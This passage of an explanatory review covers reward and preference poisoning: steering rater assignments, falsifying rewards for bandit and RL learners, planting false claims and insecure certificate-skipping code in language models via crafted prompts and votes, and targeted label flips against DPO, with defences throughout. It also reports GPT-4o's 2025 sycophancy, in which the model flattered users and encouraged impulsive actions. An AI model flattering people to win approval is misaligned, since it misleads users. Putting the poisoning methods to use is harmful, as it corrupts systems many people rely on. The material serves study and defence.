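The researchers also tried to push a model's scores both up and down, using a second dataset in which 48 people had rated how hazardous short road videos looked. Each person gave 18 ratings, and each training video received three. Assignments meant to raise the model's hazard scores raised them by 3.58 points on a 100-point scale, and assignments meant to lower the scores lowered them by 3.46. The share of videos the model rated as highly hazardous rose by 12.47 percentage points under the assignments meant to raise scores and fell by 9.47 under those meant to lower them.

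A test of accuracy would barely have detected the downward steering. The model steered downward had a mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions miss, of 0.0424, compared with 0.0419 for models trained on ordinary assignments. The model steered upward did noticeably worse, at 0.0485.

Estimating C for each person would not help either, because the people are reporting their own views honestly. On a question like safety, there may be no single right answer to check those views against. Even where there is one, the wrong person could get the low estimate. In Pac-Man, a collector could send every position near the ghost to an honest trainer who misunderstands how the ghost moves. If the learner then detected the errors, it would lower its estimate of that trainer's C, and the collector would still choose the next trainer.

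Liu and colleagues also prove that, in principle, choosing who answers which comparison is enough to reverse every majority. Their smallest example has 27 people who each rank three options. On each of the three comparisons between options, 15 people favour one option and 12 favour the other. Each person answers only one comparison, and each comparison gets nine answers. A collector who knows the rankings can assign people so that the minority view wins six to three on all three comparisons. The researchers designed the rankings to make this possible, and real opinions are harder to manipulate this way. When they gave an optimizer full knowledge of the recorded safety judgments and 120 target patterns, 29 of the patterns proved impossible to reach.

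### Fixing some assignments in advance

Checking that everyone did an equal share of the work would not reveal this manipulation, because the collector keeps each person's workload unchanged. Someone has to look at who judged what, or restrict the collector's choices beforehand.

Liu and colleagues set half of the video assignments by a rule that ignored people's past ratings and let the collector choose the rest. The gap between the models steered upward and downward fell from 7.04 points to 2.76, and from 9.00 to 3.47 with a second type of image model. Everyone still rated the same number of videos, so this protection didn't reduce the amount of feedback.

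They also grouped items by content and fixed how many items each person judged from each group. This reduced the gap for the videos to 4.99 points, compared with 6.54 when the groups ignored content, but it did not clearly help for the chatbot conversations. The groups have to match the topics people disagree on, and a designer may not know these in advance.

Another option is to check the finished model against outside ratings. The researchers had set aside ratings of 192 other videos and used them to adjust each model's scores. Shifting all the scores up or down by the same amount left some of the steering in place. When the adjustment could also stretch or compress the scale, they could no longer detect a clear effect on the share of videos rated highly hazardous. This check requires someone other than the collector to choose who supplies the reference ratings.

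Restricting assignments has a drawback when the collector is honest. An algorithm can use a record of where each person is reliable to send questions to the best-qualified teacher, as in the experiments of Daniels-Koch and Freedman. Fixing half of the assignments without regard to that record would give up part of this benefit to protect against a collector who uses the record to choose the wrong people.

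## Trainers who corrupt the reward itself

Some trainers supply the reward themselves, like a robot operator who also reports whether the robot succeeded. A chatbot may similarly learn from how pleased its users sound. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chatbot that compliments a hostile user, who replies angrily. The chatbot treats the anger as a negative reward.

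Researchers call this kind of deliberate falsification reward poisoning. REPaIR has no defence against it, and Everitt and colleagues proved that it is impossible to detect from the rewards alone.

### Two actions and one false report

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first always earns 1.0 and the second 0.8, but the trainer always reports 0.7 for the first. The learner tries both, concludes that the second is better and settles on it, losing 0.2 on every step. The false reports are consistent with one another, and an honest trainer would send the same ones if the first action earned 0.7.

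The trainer has to lie only when the learner tries the first action, which happens less and less often. A standard rule for choosing actions, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. An action's bonus shrinks as the learner tries it more. The table gives approximate results for the version of UCB in Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*.

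| Steps | False reports | Share of reports that are false | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,900 | 19% | 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 5,400 | 5% | 19,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% | 198,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 12,000 | 0.1% | 2 million |

With honest reports, the learner would lose only about 500 points in a million steps. Yet more than 99% of the hostile trainer's reports over that period are true, so even someone who could check every report would rate this trainer's reliability close to 1.

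Rangi and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They study learners that choose among a fixed set of actions for T steps, and call a learner efficient if its regret grows only with log T. An attacker who sees each action before altering its reward can make any efficient learner's regret grow in proportion to T, using an expected number of false rewards that grows only with log T. Efficient learners are vulnerable because they quickly give up on an action that looks worse.

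No attacker can do this to UCB with substantially fewer false rewards, because in a long enough run of T steps, UCB tries every action at least log(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. This gives little protection, since log(T/2) is only about 13 for a million steps.

### How large the lies must be

Zhang and colleagues study tasks with delayed consequences and ask how far an attacker must be able to change each reward. Their learner uses Q-learning with a discount factor γ of 0.9, which means that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. If the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the largest possible effect on a Q-value is Δ + 0.9Δ + 0.81Δ and so on, which adds up to Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ. The Q-values of two actions can therefore move towards each other by at most 20Δ. If the best action leads by more than that in every state, the learner eventually finds the right policy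 whatever the attacker does. In general, the learner is safe if

Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest lead of a best action) / 2

An attacker can certainly impose a chosen policy if

Δ > (1 + γ) × (largest lead the attacker must overcome) / 2

When the two leads are equal and γ is 0.9, the second threshold is 19 times the first. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the thresholds are equal. In the two-action example, both are then 0.1, because an attacker can close the gap of 0.2 by underrating the better action and overrating the other by 0.1 each.

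The paper's main example is a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each move costs 0.1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost position. The learner is safe if the limit on how much the attacker can change each reward is below 0.0069, and the attacker can succeed if the limit is above 0.132. In simulations, attacks also succeeded at 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary. The safety guarantee requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, but the simulated learners used a fixed rate of 0.9.

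Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions score much higher than bad ones. This helps only if the range of rewards an attacker can give stays the same. Doubling every reward doubles the gaps between good and bad actions, but if trainers then use a scale twice as wide, an attacker can also falsify rewards by twice as much.

### Attackers who follow the learner's progress

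A *non-adaptive* attacker changes a reward based on the state, the action and its result. An *adaptive* attacker also uses the learner's current estimates, which can make the attack much faster.

The row of positions shows why a non-adaptive attack can be slow. The learner acts at random on 10% of steps, so once it prefers going right, it moves left on only 5% of steps. According to the paper's equations, a learner that starts next to the goal needs about 8,000 steps on average to reach the leftmost position, three moves away. Each extra position multiplies this time by about 19. False rewards at the leftmost position have no effect until the learner gets there. An adaptive attacker can use false rewards along the way to draw the learner there.

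Zhang and colleagues counted the steps, out of 100,000, on which the learner's preferences did not match the attacker's chosen policy. The average over 1,000 runs was 9,430 for a non-adaptive attack that could change each reward by up to 0.2, and 30.4 for an adaptive attack with a limit of 1. The higher limit does not explain most of this difference, because raising the limit to 1 improved the best non-adaptive attack only slightly. The best adaptive attack at that limit needed 13 steps. But with a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

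In rows of 3 to 12 positions, the time needed for non-adaptive attacks grew roughly exponentially with the row's length, while the time needed for adaptive attacks grew linearly. The theorem behind the adaptive attacks' speed requires that the attacker make large changes to rewards and want to control only a few states, as a trainer corrupting rewards in a targeted way would.

An adaptive attacker may sacrifice consistency for speed. It may reward the same move differently from one visit to the next, whereas a non-adaptive attacker can give the learner false rewards that never change. This inconsistency would look suspicious in a task with fixed rewards, but less so coming from a human trainer, because honest people also change their minds and standards.

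The adaptive attacker in these experiments knew the task and could see the learner's Q-values, which a human trainer normally cannot. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) tested an attacker that knew neither the learning algorithm nor the details of the task and changed rewards on only a small fraction of training steps. The deep-learning programs they attacked still learned significantly worse policies in most cases. Hiding the learner's workings from a trainer therefore offers little protection, although these attacks aimed only to lower performance, which is easier than imposing a particular policy.

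### Teaching the learner a chosen policy

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, prove that an attacker who can change rewards freely can make any policy look best. The attacker only has to ensure that the chosen policy beats those that differ from it in a single state. In a task with 100 states and two actions, that means checking 100 policies instead of all 2^100.

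They also give upper and lower bounds on the size of the changes. Suppose the attacker in the two-action example wants the second action to lead by 0.1. The bounds imply that the largest change to any reward must be at least 0.15 and need not exceed 0.3. Reporting 0.85 for the first action and 0.95 for the second keeps the largest change to 0.15, while reporting 0.7 and 0.8 requires a change of 0.3.

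The smaller lie requires a far larger total change to the rewards. The attacker falsifies the reward for the action that the learner settles on and therefore has to lie on nearly every step, so the changes add up to 150,000 points over a million steps. With the larger lie, the reward for the second action is true, and the changes add up to only about 2,700 points.

Rakhsha and colleagues show that the same is true of larger tasks. If the attacker leaves the chosen policy's own rewards unchanged, and the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, then the fraction of steps on which the learner departs from the chosen policy and the average change to the rewards both shrink towards zero. The attacker must know the task but not the learner's algorithm. They confirmed the pattern in a simulated four-state task over 100,000 steps. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement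 Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, covers learners that discount future rewards, including Q-learning.

A successful saboteur of this kind therefore becomes more truthful over time. Giving more weight to recent reports would only improve the saboteur's score, although it helps against an adviser who starts well and lies later.

### Problems that resist poisoning

A learner that generalizes between actions can be harder to steer. Suppose it chooses a low, medium or high speed and assumes that reward changes linearly with speed. The true rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A trainer who wants the learner to choose the low speed can report 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which also lie on a straight line. But no straight line makes the medium speed the best, because its reward is always the average of the other two. To hold the learner at medium speed, the trainer would have to keep reporting rewards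 that do not fit a straight line.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for linear decision problems. In these problems, a list of numerical features describes each action in each state, and both the reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend linearly on the features. The test checks for a false reward function that is also linear, matches the true reward wherever the learner follows the attacker's policy, and makes that policy best by a positive margin.

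If such a function exists, the total change to rewards can grow more slowly than the number of training episodes, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. If none exists, the total must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no special defences. A learner that stores a separate value for every state and action is a special case with no shared features to protect it.

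Whether a learner resists a trainer depends on which policy the trainer wants. In the speed example, the learner resists a trainer who wants medium speed but not one who wants low speed, the worst option.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tried the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. Because these tasks are not linear, they trained a program to produce linear approximations, and collected 100 that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. This is good evidence that the test is useful for the approximations. It does not establish whether a particular task is safe, because the same task could be vulnerable in one approximation and robust in another. Other attacks might also succeed where the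 ones they tried failed.

### Learning under a corruption budget

A learner can limit the damage from corrupted rewards without identifying who corrupted them or why. One approach assumes a *corruption budget*, a limit on the total amount by which the rewards can be altered. Its guarantees hold whether the cause is a saboteur, a broken sensor or a sincere misunderstanding, so they don't help decide whether to retrain the trainer or exclude them.

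The strength of the guarantee depends on when the attacker acts. Some algorithms assume that the attacker must falsify rewards before seeing which action the learner takes, but a trainer who judges the learner's moves always sees the action first. In the two-action example, an attacker who had to act before seeing the action would need to falsify the first action's reward on every step, in case the learner tried it. Over a million steps, that would require a budget of 300,000 instead of 2,700.

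For attackers who do see the action, Rangi and colleagues cite an algorithm whose regret, ignoring constant factors, is at most

√T + budget × log T

With a budget of 2,700 and a million steps, this comes to about 38,000 points, compared with the 198,000 that UCB loses. But the learner must be given the budget in advance. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term equal to the square of the budget, here about 7 million, which makes it useless because the learner cannot lose more than 200,000 points in this example.

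These algorithms test worse-looking actions for longer than an efficient learner would, which wastes reward when the trainer is honest. With no corruption, the bound above is still √T, or 1,000 for a million steps, compared with log T, or about 14, for an efficient learner. These figures leave out constants, so they are only a rough guide to how much reward the extra testing loses.

Similar guarantees exist for tasks with many states. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), the number of corruptions multiplies the learner's ordinary regret. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) describes an algorithm for which corruption adds to the regret rather than multiplying it. For linear problems, the added amount is close to the lowest any algorithm could guarantee.

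Corruption budgets work for brief or occasional corruption but offer little protection against a trainer who lies whenever the ghost is next to Pac-Man. If the ghost is there on 5% of moves, the total corruption grows in proportion to the length of training, and so does the damage the guarantee allows. An honest trainer who misjudges the same positions uses up the budget just as quickly.

### Checking some of the rewards

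Rangi and colleagues also consider a learner that can pay to see the true reward on chosen steps, for example through an audit. It checks every reward until it is confident which action is best, then takes that action for the remaining steps and ignores the reports. The number of checks grows with

log T / gap²

where the gap is the difference between the best action and another one. For the two-action example, this comes to about 345 checks in a million steps, again ignoring constant factors. The learner's regret then grows only with log T, as it would with an honest trainer, even if every unchecked report is false. Rangi and colleagues prove that no method can restore this rate with substantially fewer checks.

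The guarantee is weaker when the number of checks is fixed in advance. With 200 checks shared between two actions, the learner cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than √(2/200), or 0.1. If the difference is smaller than that, the learner may choose the worse action and lose the difference on every later step. When the attacker's budget is unlimited, full recovery requires the number of checks to grow in proportion to T.

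If the trainer is honest, the checks use just as many resources and gain nothing, because the learner could have relied on the trainer's reports. The method also needs a source of true rewards that the trainer does not control. Comparing the two could show that the trainer always reports the first action's reward as 0.3 too low, but a trainer who misunderstood the rating scale might make the same error.

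Rangi and colleagues leave tasks with many states to future work. In Pac-Man, checking each of the four moves ten times in just the 960 states where the ghost is adjacent would take 38,400 checks.

### Preparing for the worst case

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) presents a defense that uses no true rewards. The learner assumes that the attacker made the smallest changes that would put its chosen policy ahead by a certain margin. The learner then works out every set of true rewards that could have led to the reported ones and picks the policy with the best worst-case result.

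Suppose the learner sees rewards of 0.85 and 0.95 for two actions and suspects that an attacker altered them to make the second look better by 0.1. The true rewards could be 0.85 + x and 0.95 − x, for any x of zero or more. Always choosing the second action could earn far less than 0.95, because x might be large. Choosing each action half the time cancels x out and guarantees an average of 0.90, which is the most any mixture can guarantee.

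| What the learner does | Average reward if the reports are true | Average reward if the true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reports | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chooses each action half the time | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The defence halves the loss from the attack, but a learner with an honest trainer gives up 0.05 on every step. The learner cannot tell whether its trainer is honest, because the reports are the same in both cases. Someone has to decide beforehand how large a lead can be and still count as suspicious. If that limit is too low, the learner follows the attacker's policy exactly as it would without a defence, and if it is too high, the learner may abandon a policy that really is best.

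Banihashem and colleagues prove in general that, if their assumptions hold, the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the reported rewards. The learner therefore knows a minimum for its true performance even though it never sees a true reward. In a four-state example, the defence raised the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, when the best possible score was 0.34. (A caption in the paper appears to swap the true and reported scores of the attacker's policy, and −0.42 is the reading that fits the text.)

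The defence relies on finding actions that trail by exactly the attacker's margin, so random noise added to the rewards after the attack makes the defence less effective. In simulations, it still did better than no defence. A strategic attacker could also choose a margin larger than the learner considers suspicious, but this requires larger changes to the rewards.

The guarantee does not cover most honest mistakes. A trainer with a misconception has no reason to change the rewards only as much as needed to put a particular policy ahead, so the true rewards may not be among those the learner considers.

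## Language models trained on users' votes

Any user can reward a chatbot's reply with a thumbs up, and some companies train their language models on these votes. In the Pac-Man experiments, a false judgment affected the learner in only one arrangement of the board. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so a false vote in one conversation can change what the model tells other people.

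A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training on an upvote makes the upvoted reply more probable, and training on a downvote makes the downvoted reply less probable. Training on a comparison makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Some systems first turn the votes into a reward signal, then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more common. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) skips this step and trains directly on single votes, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does the same with comparisons. Both measure changes against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the new model from changing too much.

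### Planting a false claim

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could teach a model a false claim using only prompts and votes. The model writes every reply, so the user cannot submit a false answer as training data. Instead, the user words a request so that the model is about equally likely to give a false answer or an ordinary one, then upvotes the false answers and downvotes the ordinary ones.

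The balance between true and false answers matters because the user cannot upvote a false answer that never appears, and an upvote changes little if the model already gives that answer every time. In tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two smaller models gave it 47% and 68% of the time. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on votes, so its result shows only that a stronger model will produce the replies this attack needs.

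The training experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and the main results come from a model called Zephyr. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The researchers assigned the false votes themselves when they built the training set, so the experiments simulated a malicious user and did not involve a live service.

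After training with KTO, they tested the model without the attack prompts. One planted claim was that an invented animal existed. Given a choice between this claim and a correct statement, the original model chose the claim 5% of the time. The basic attack raised this to 51%. Random choice would give 50%, so the basic attack removed the model's preference for the correct statement but didn't make it prefer the claim. The rate reached 65% when the attack prompts also contained the question that the user wanted the model to answer falsely.

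False financial news had a larger effect. The model chose it 34% of the time before the attack and 81% afterwards. The starting rate was probably this high because small models often guess when a question about markets is ambiguous. With only 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a company that checked only for lost ability would have missed the attack.

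### Where the attack was weak

Poisoned feedback mostly failed to change the model's open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% poisoned, but even 2,000 poisoned examples did not make the model repeat the claims about invented animals or financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time, but an attacker who has to supply half of all the feedback is much less of a threat than one who needs 100 votes.

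Part of this gap may come from the training settings, which differed between the two kinds of test. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from breaking down.

The training method can change open-ended answers. When the researchers paired the question directly with the false answer in the training data, the model gave the false answer in 93% of open-ended tests. An ordinary user cannot do this, and their influence is limited because they must teach the claim indirectly, through requests that differ from the ones other people will make.

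Insecure code was an exception. The researchers rewarded programs that skip a standard check of a website's identity, an omission that leaves the connection open to interception and that a programmer may not notice. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended tests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it state something that contradicts what it has learned. If so, bad practices are a more realistic danger than invented facts.

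The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The model chose the claim about the invented animal in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The result suggests that the vulnerability is not unique to KTO, but it gives little reason to expect an equally serious attack on DPO.

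### Why honest votes do not cancel the false ones

Adding 10,000 clean examples did little to stop the false financial news. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while honest votes about other subjects push it in unrelated directions.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each vote moves the model's parameters by one unit and that the parameters can move in 1,000 independent directions. A hundred votes for the same false claim then move them 100 units in one direction. If 10,000 honest votes push in random directions, their combined effect along that one direction is typically only about 3 units (the square root of 10,000/1,000), and it is as likely to support the claim as to oppose it.

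A hundred honest votes against the same claim could cancel the false ones, but few honest users will ask about it. The trainer who lies only near the ghost has the same advantage, because most honest feedback is about other situations.

For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also trained on the data only once, so adding clean examples made training longer without reducing the weight of each false vote.

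This does not mean that 100 votes could change a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so honest votes could outnumber one attacker's by far more than 100 to 1. A company may also filter the votes or train on only some of them. Training on a random sample should help more than collecting extra honest votes, because it reduces the number of false votes used in training. If the company used one vote in 1,000, an attacker would have to cast 100,000 false votes to get about 100 of them into the training data.

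### What the attacker's record would look like

If one account cast 200 false votes and nothing else, and someone checked them, its estimated C would be close to 0. The company could then exclude the account or reverse its votes. But an attacker could spread the false votes over 40 accounts, each casting five false votes and 95 honest ones. Each account would then have a C of 0.95, and a filter that removes whole users would probably keep them all.

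A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a false vote. The user asks the model to give one of two answers and it does, so a reviewer who checks only whether the reply followed the request would agree with the upvote. The harm comes later, when training leads the model to give the same answer to people who asked an ordinary question. To catch this, the reviewer would have to consider whether the reply would be a good answer for someone else.

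Other users' votes would not help much either, because nobody else has voted on these replies. The model's answers from before training are a better check. Zephyr initially rejected the invented animal in 95% of tests, so a filter could flag votes that contradict those earlier answers. The filter would be less reliable for the financial news, which the model already accepted about a third of the time, and it would also flag honest users who were correcting the model's mistakes.

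### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker with access to a finished set of comparisons can also reverse some of the labels, so that the rejected reply appears to be the preferred one. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out which labels to reverse. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They assume that the attacker knows the data and how the model represents each reply. They also assume that the model is log-linear, which means it scores a reply by a weighted sum of numerical features and is simpler than a full language model.

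Let v be the features of the preferred reply minus those of the rejected one, and let m be the model's current margin in favour of the preferred reply, measured against the frozen copy. With a constant β that controls the strength of training, the comparison pushes the weights by

β · σ(−m) · v

where σ is the logistic function. The push is strong when the model disagrees with the label and fades as the model comes to agree. If the attacker reverses the label, the push becomes

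−β · σ(m) · v

Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the difference between the two pushes is β · v, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins, then look for a set of flips whose effects add up to the change they want.

Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no small set exists. Suppose that no single flip can shift the training signal by more than one unit, and that μ measures the greatest similarity between the directions of any two flips, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Then K flips can shift the signal by at most

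√(K + μ·K·(K − 1))

For 100 flips, this limit is 10 units if μ is 0, about 33 if μ is 0.1, and 100 if μ is 1. Flips add up to the most when they point in similar directions, as false votes for a single claim do.

The experiments with real data were small. In one, the researchers took 50 comparisons based on Reddit posts, picked seven to flip, and calculated the target those flips would produce. Two search methods each recovered all seven from the target alone. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the honest policy as from the target policy. This supports the mathematics, but the researchers had chosen a target that seven flips could reach. Someone who wanted a particular harmful policy might need many more flips, or find that no set of flips would work.

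### The same error rate, seven times the damage

Random label flips mostly weaken what the model learns, while flips chosen by an adversary can change the direction of learning. If 30% of labels flip at random, the 70% that remain correct outweigh them. At the start of training, the average gradient then has 40% of its normal strength but still points in the right direction.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measured the difference and tested some defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They flipped 48,000 of 160,000 Reddit comparisons (30%) in three ways. The first method chose flips at random, the second chose those with the largest individual effects, and the third chose flips that would together move the policy away from its starting point by about as much as honest training would, but in the opposite direction.

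The table shows how much each trained policy differs from one trained by plain DPO on the correct labels. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, calculated over 100 possible replies to each prompt. Zero means the policies are identical, and larger numbers mean a greater difference but not necessarily worse replies.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Flips aimed at a target |
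|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty for large changes | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

With plain DPO, the targeted flips moved the policy seven times as far as random ones, although 70% of the labels were correct in every attacked dataset. If the flips were spread evenly over the labelers, each labeler would have a C of 0.7 in all three cases.

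Knowing the error rate can make matters worse. The corrected version of DPO is given the true rate of 30% and treats the errors as random. At the start of training, it multiplies each vote's effect on the policy by 1/(1 − 2 × 0.3), or 2.5, which on average makes up for the signal lost to random flips. Against random flips, the correction cut the shift from 0.041 to 0.010. Against targeted flips, it amplified the attacker's signal, and the policy ended up almost four times as far away as with no correction.

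### Defences that do not look for the liar

Yang and colleagues' own defence, trimming, removes the comparisons that would do the most damage if someone had flipped their labels, without trying to find the flipped labels. The size of a flip's effect depends only on how much the features of the two replies differ, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which label is correct.

Trimming worked very well against an attacker who chose exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped labels and did slightly worse than plain DPO, because it also discarded useful honest comparisons.

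Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting policy helped more. The penalty alone reduced the shift caused by the targeted attack from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it slightly further, to 0.118. But the penalty also limits what the model learns when every label is honest, causing a shift of 0.069. Trimming also shifts the policy if the defender wrongly expects an attack. Removing 30% of the comparisons from clean data moved it by 0.018.

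Flipping 30% of labels is a severe test, and the defences can do worse than plain DPO against smaller attacks. In a separate experiment with 6,000 Reddit comparisons, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels moved plain DPO by 0.015 and the versions with a penalty by 0.030. At 30%, plain DPO moved by 0.110 and the versions with a penalty by about 0.04. These figures compare only two replies per prompt, so they are not on the same scale as those in the table.

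Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far any set of flips can move a defended policy, even if the attacker knows the defence. The limit holds only if the defender supplies a maximum number of flips and training stays within a bounded region. It applies only to log-linear models, because in more complex ones the effect of a flip changes as the model learns. Even when these conditions are met, the defence may do no better than plain DPO against a particular attack.

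### Flattery without an attacker

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it instead of giving better answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

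The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes can favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI also mentions changes to memory and the use of fresher data, but reports no test that separates the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that honest votes can contribute to a harmful change, but not that they caused this one alone.

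This could happen without any user lying. A thumbs up means that a user liked a reply, and the users presumably did. But if many users slightly prefer flattery, their votes add up just as an attacker's would. If users prefer a flattering reply to a candid one 52% of the time, flattery would win a million comparisons by about 40,000 votes. In one user's 50 comparisons, it would typically win by 26 to 24, and chance alone usually shifts such a count by three or four votes.

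Estimating C for each user would not have revealed the problem. If the estimate measured agreement with other users, people who liked flattery would score well because many others liked it too. If it measured agreement with experts who preferred candid replies, nearly everyone's score would fall slightly, and no small group would stand out. Removing the lowest scorers would leave most of the bias toward flattery in place.

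OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. It tested the new model on a small number of users and measured their votes, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. The results were good, but the model had been trained partly on the same kind of evidence, so it would do well if it had learned to win votes. OpenAI's other automated tests also had good results, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

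Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their opinion was closer to an outside check, because they judged the replies against the company's standards rather than reporting what they enjoyed. OpenAI released the update anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

Discarding users' votes would also remove a signal that OpenAI says is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and be prepared to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users' votes looked good.
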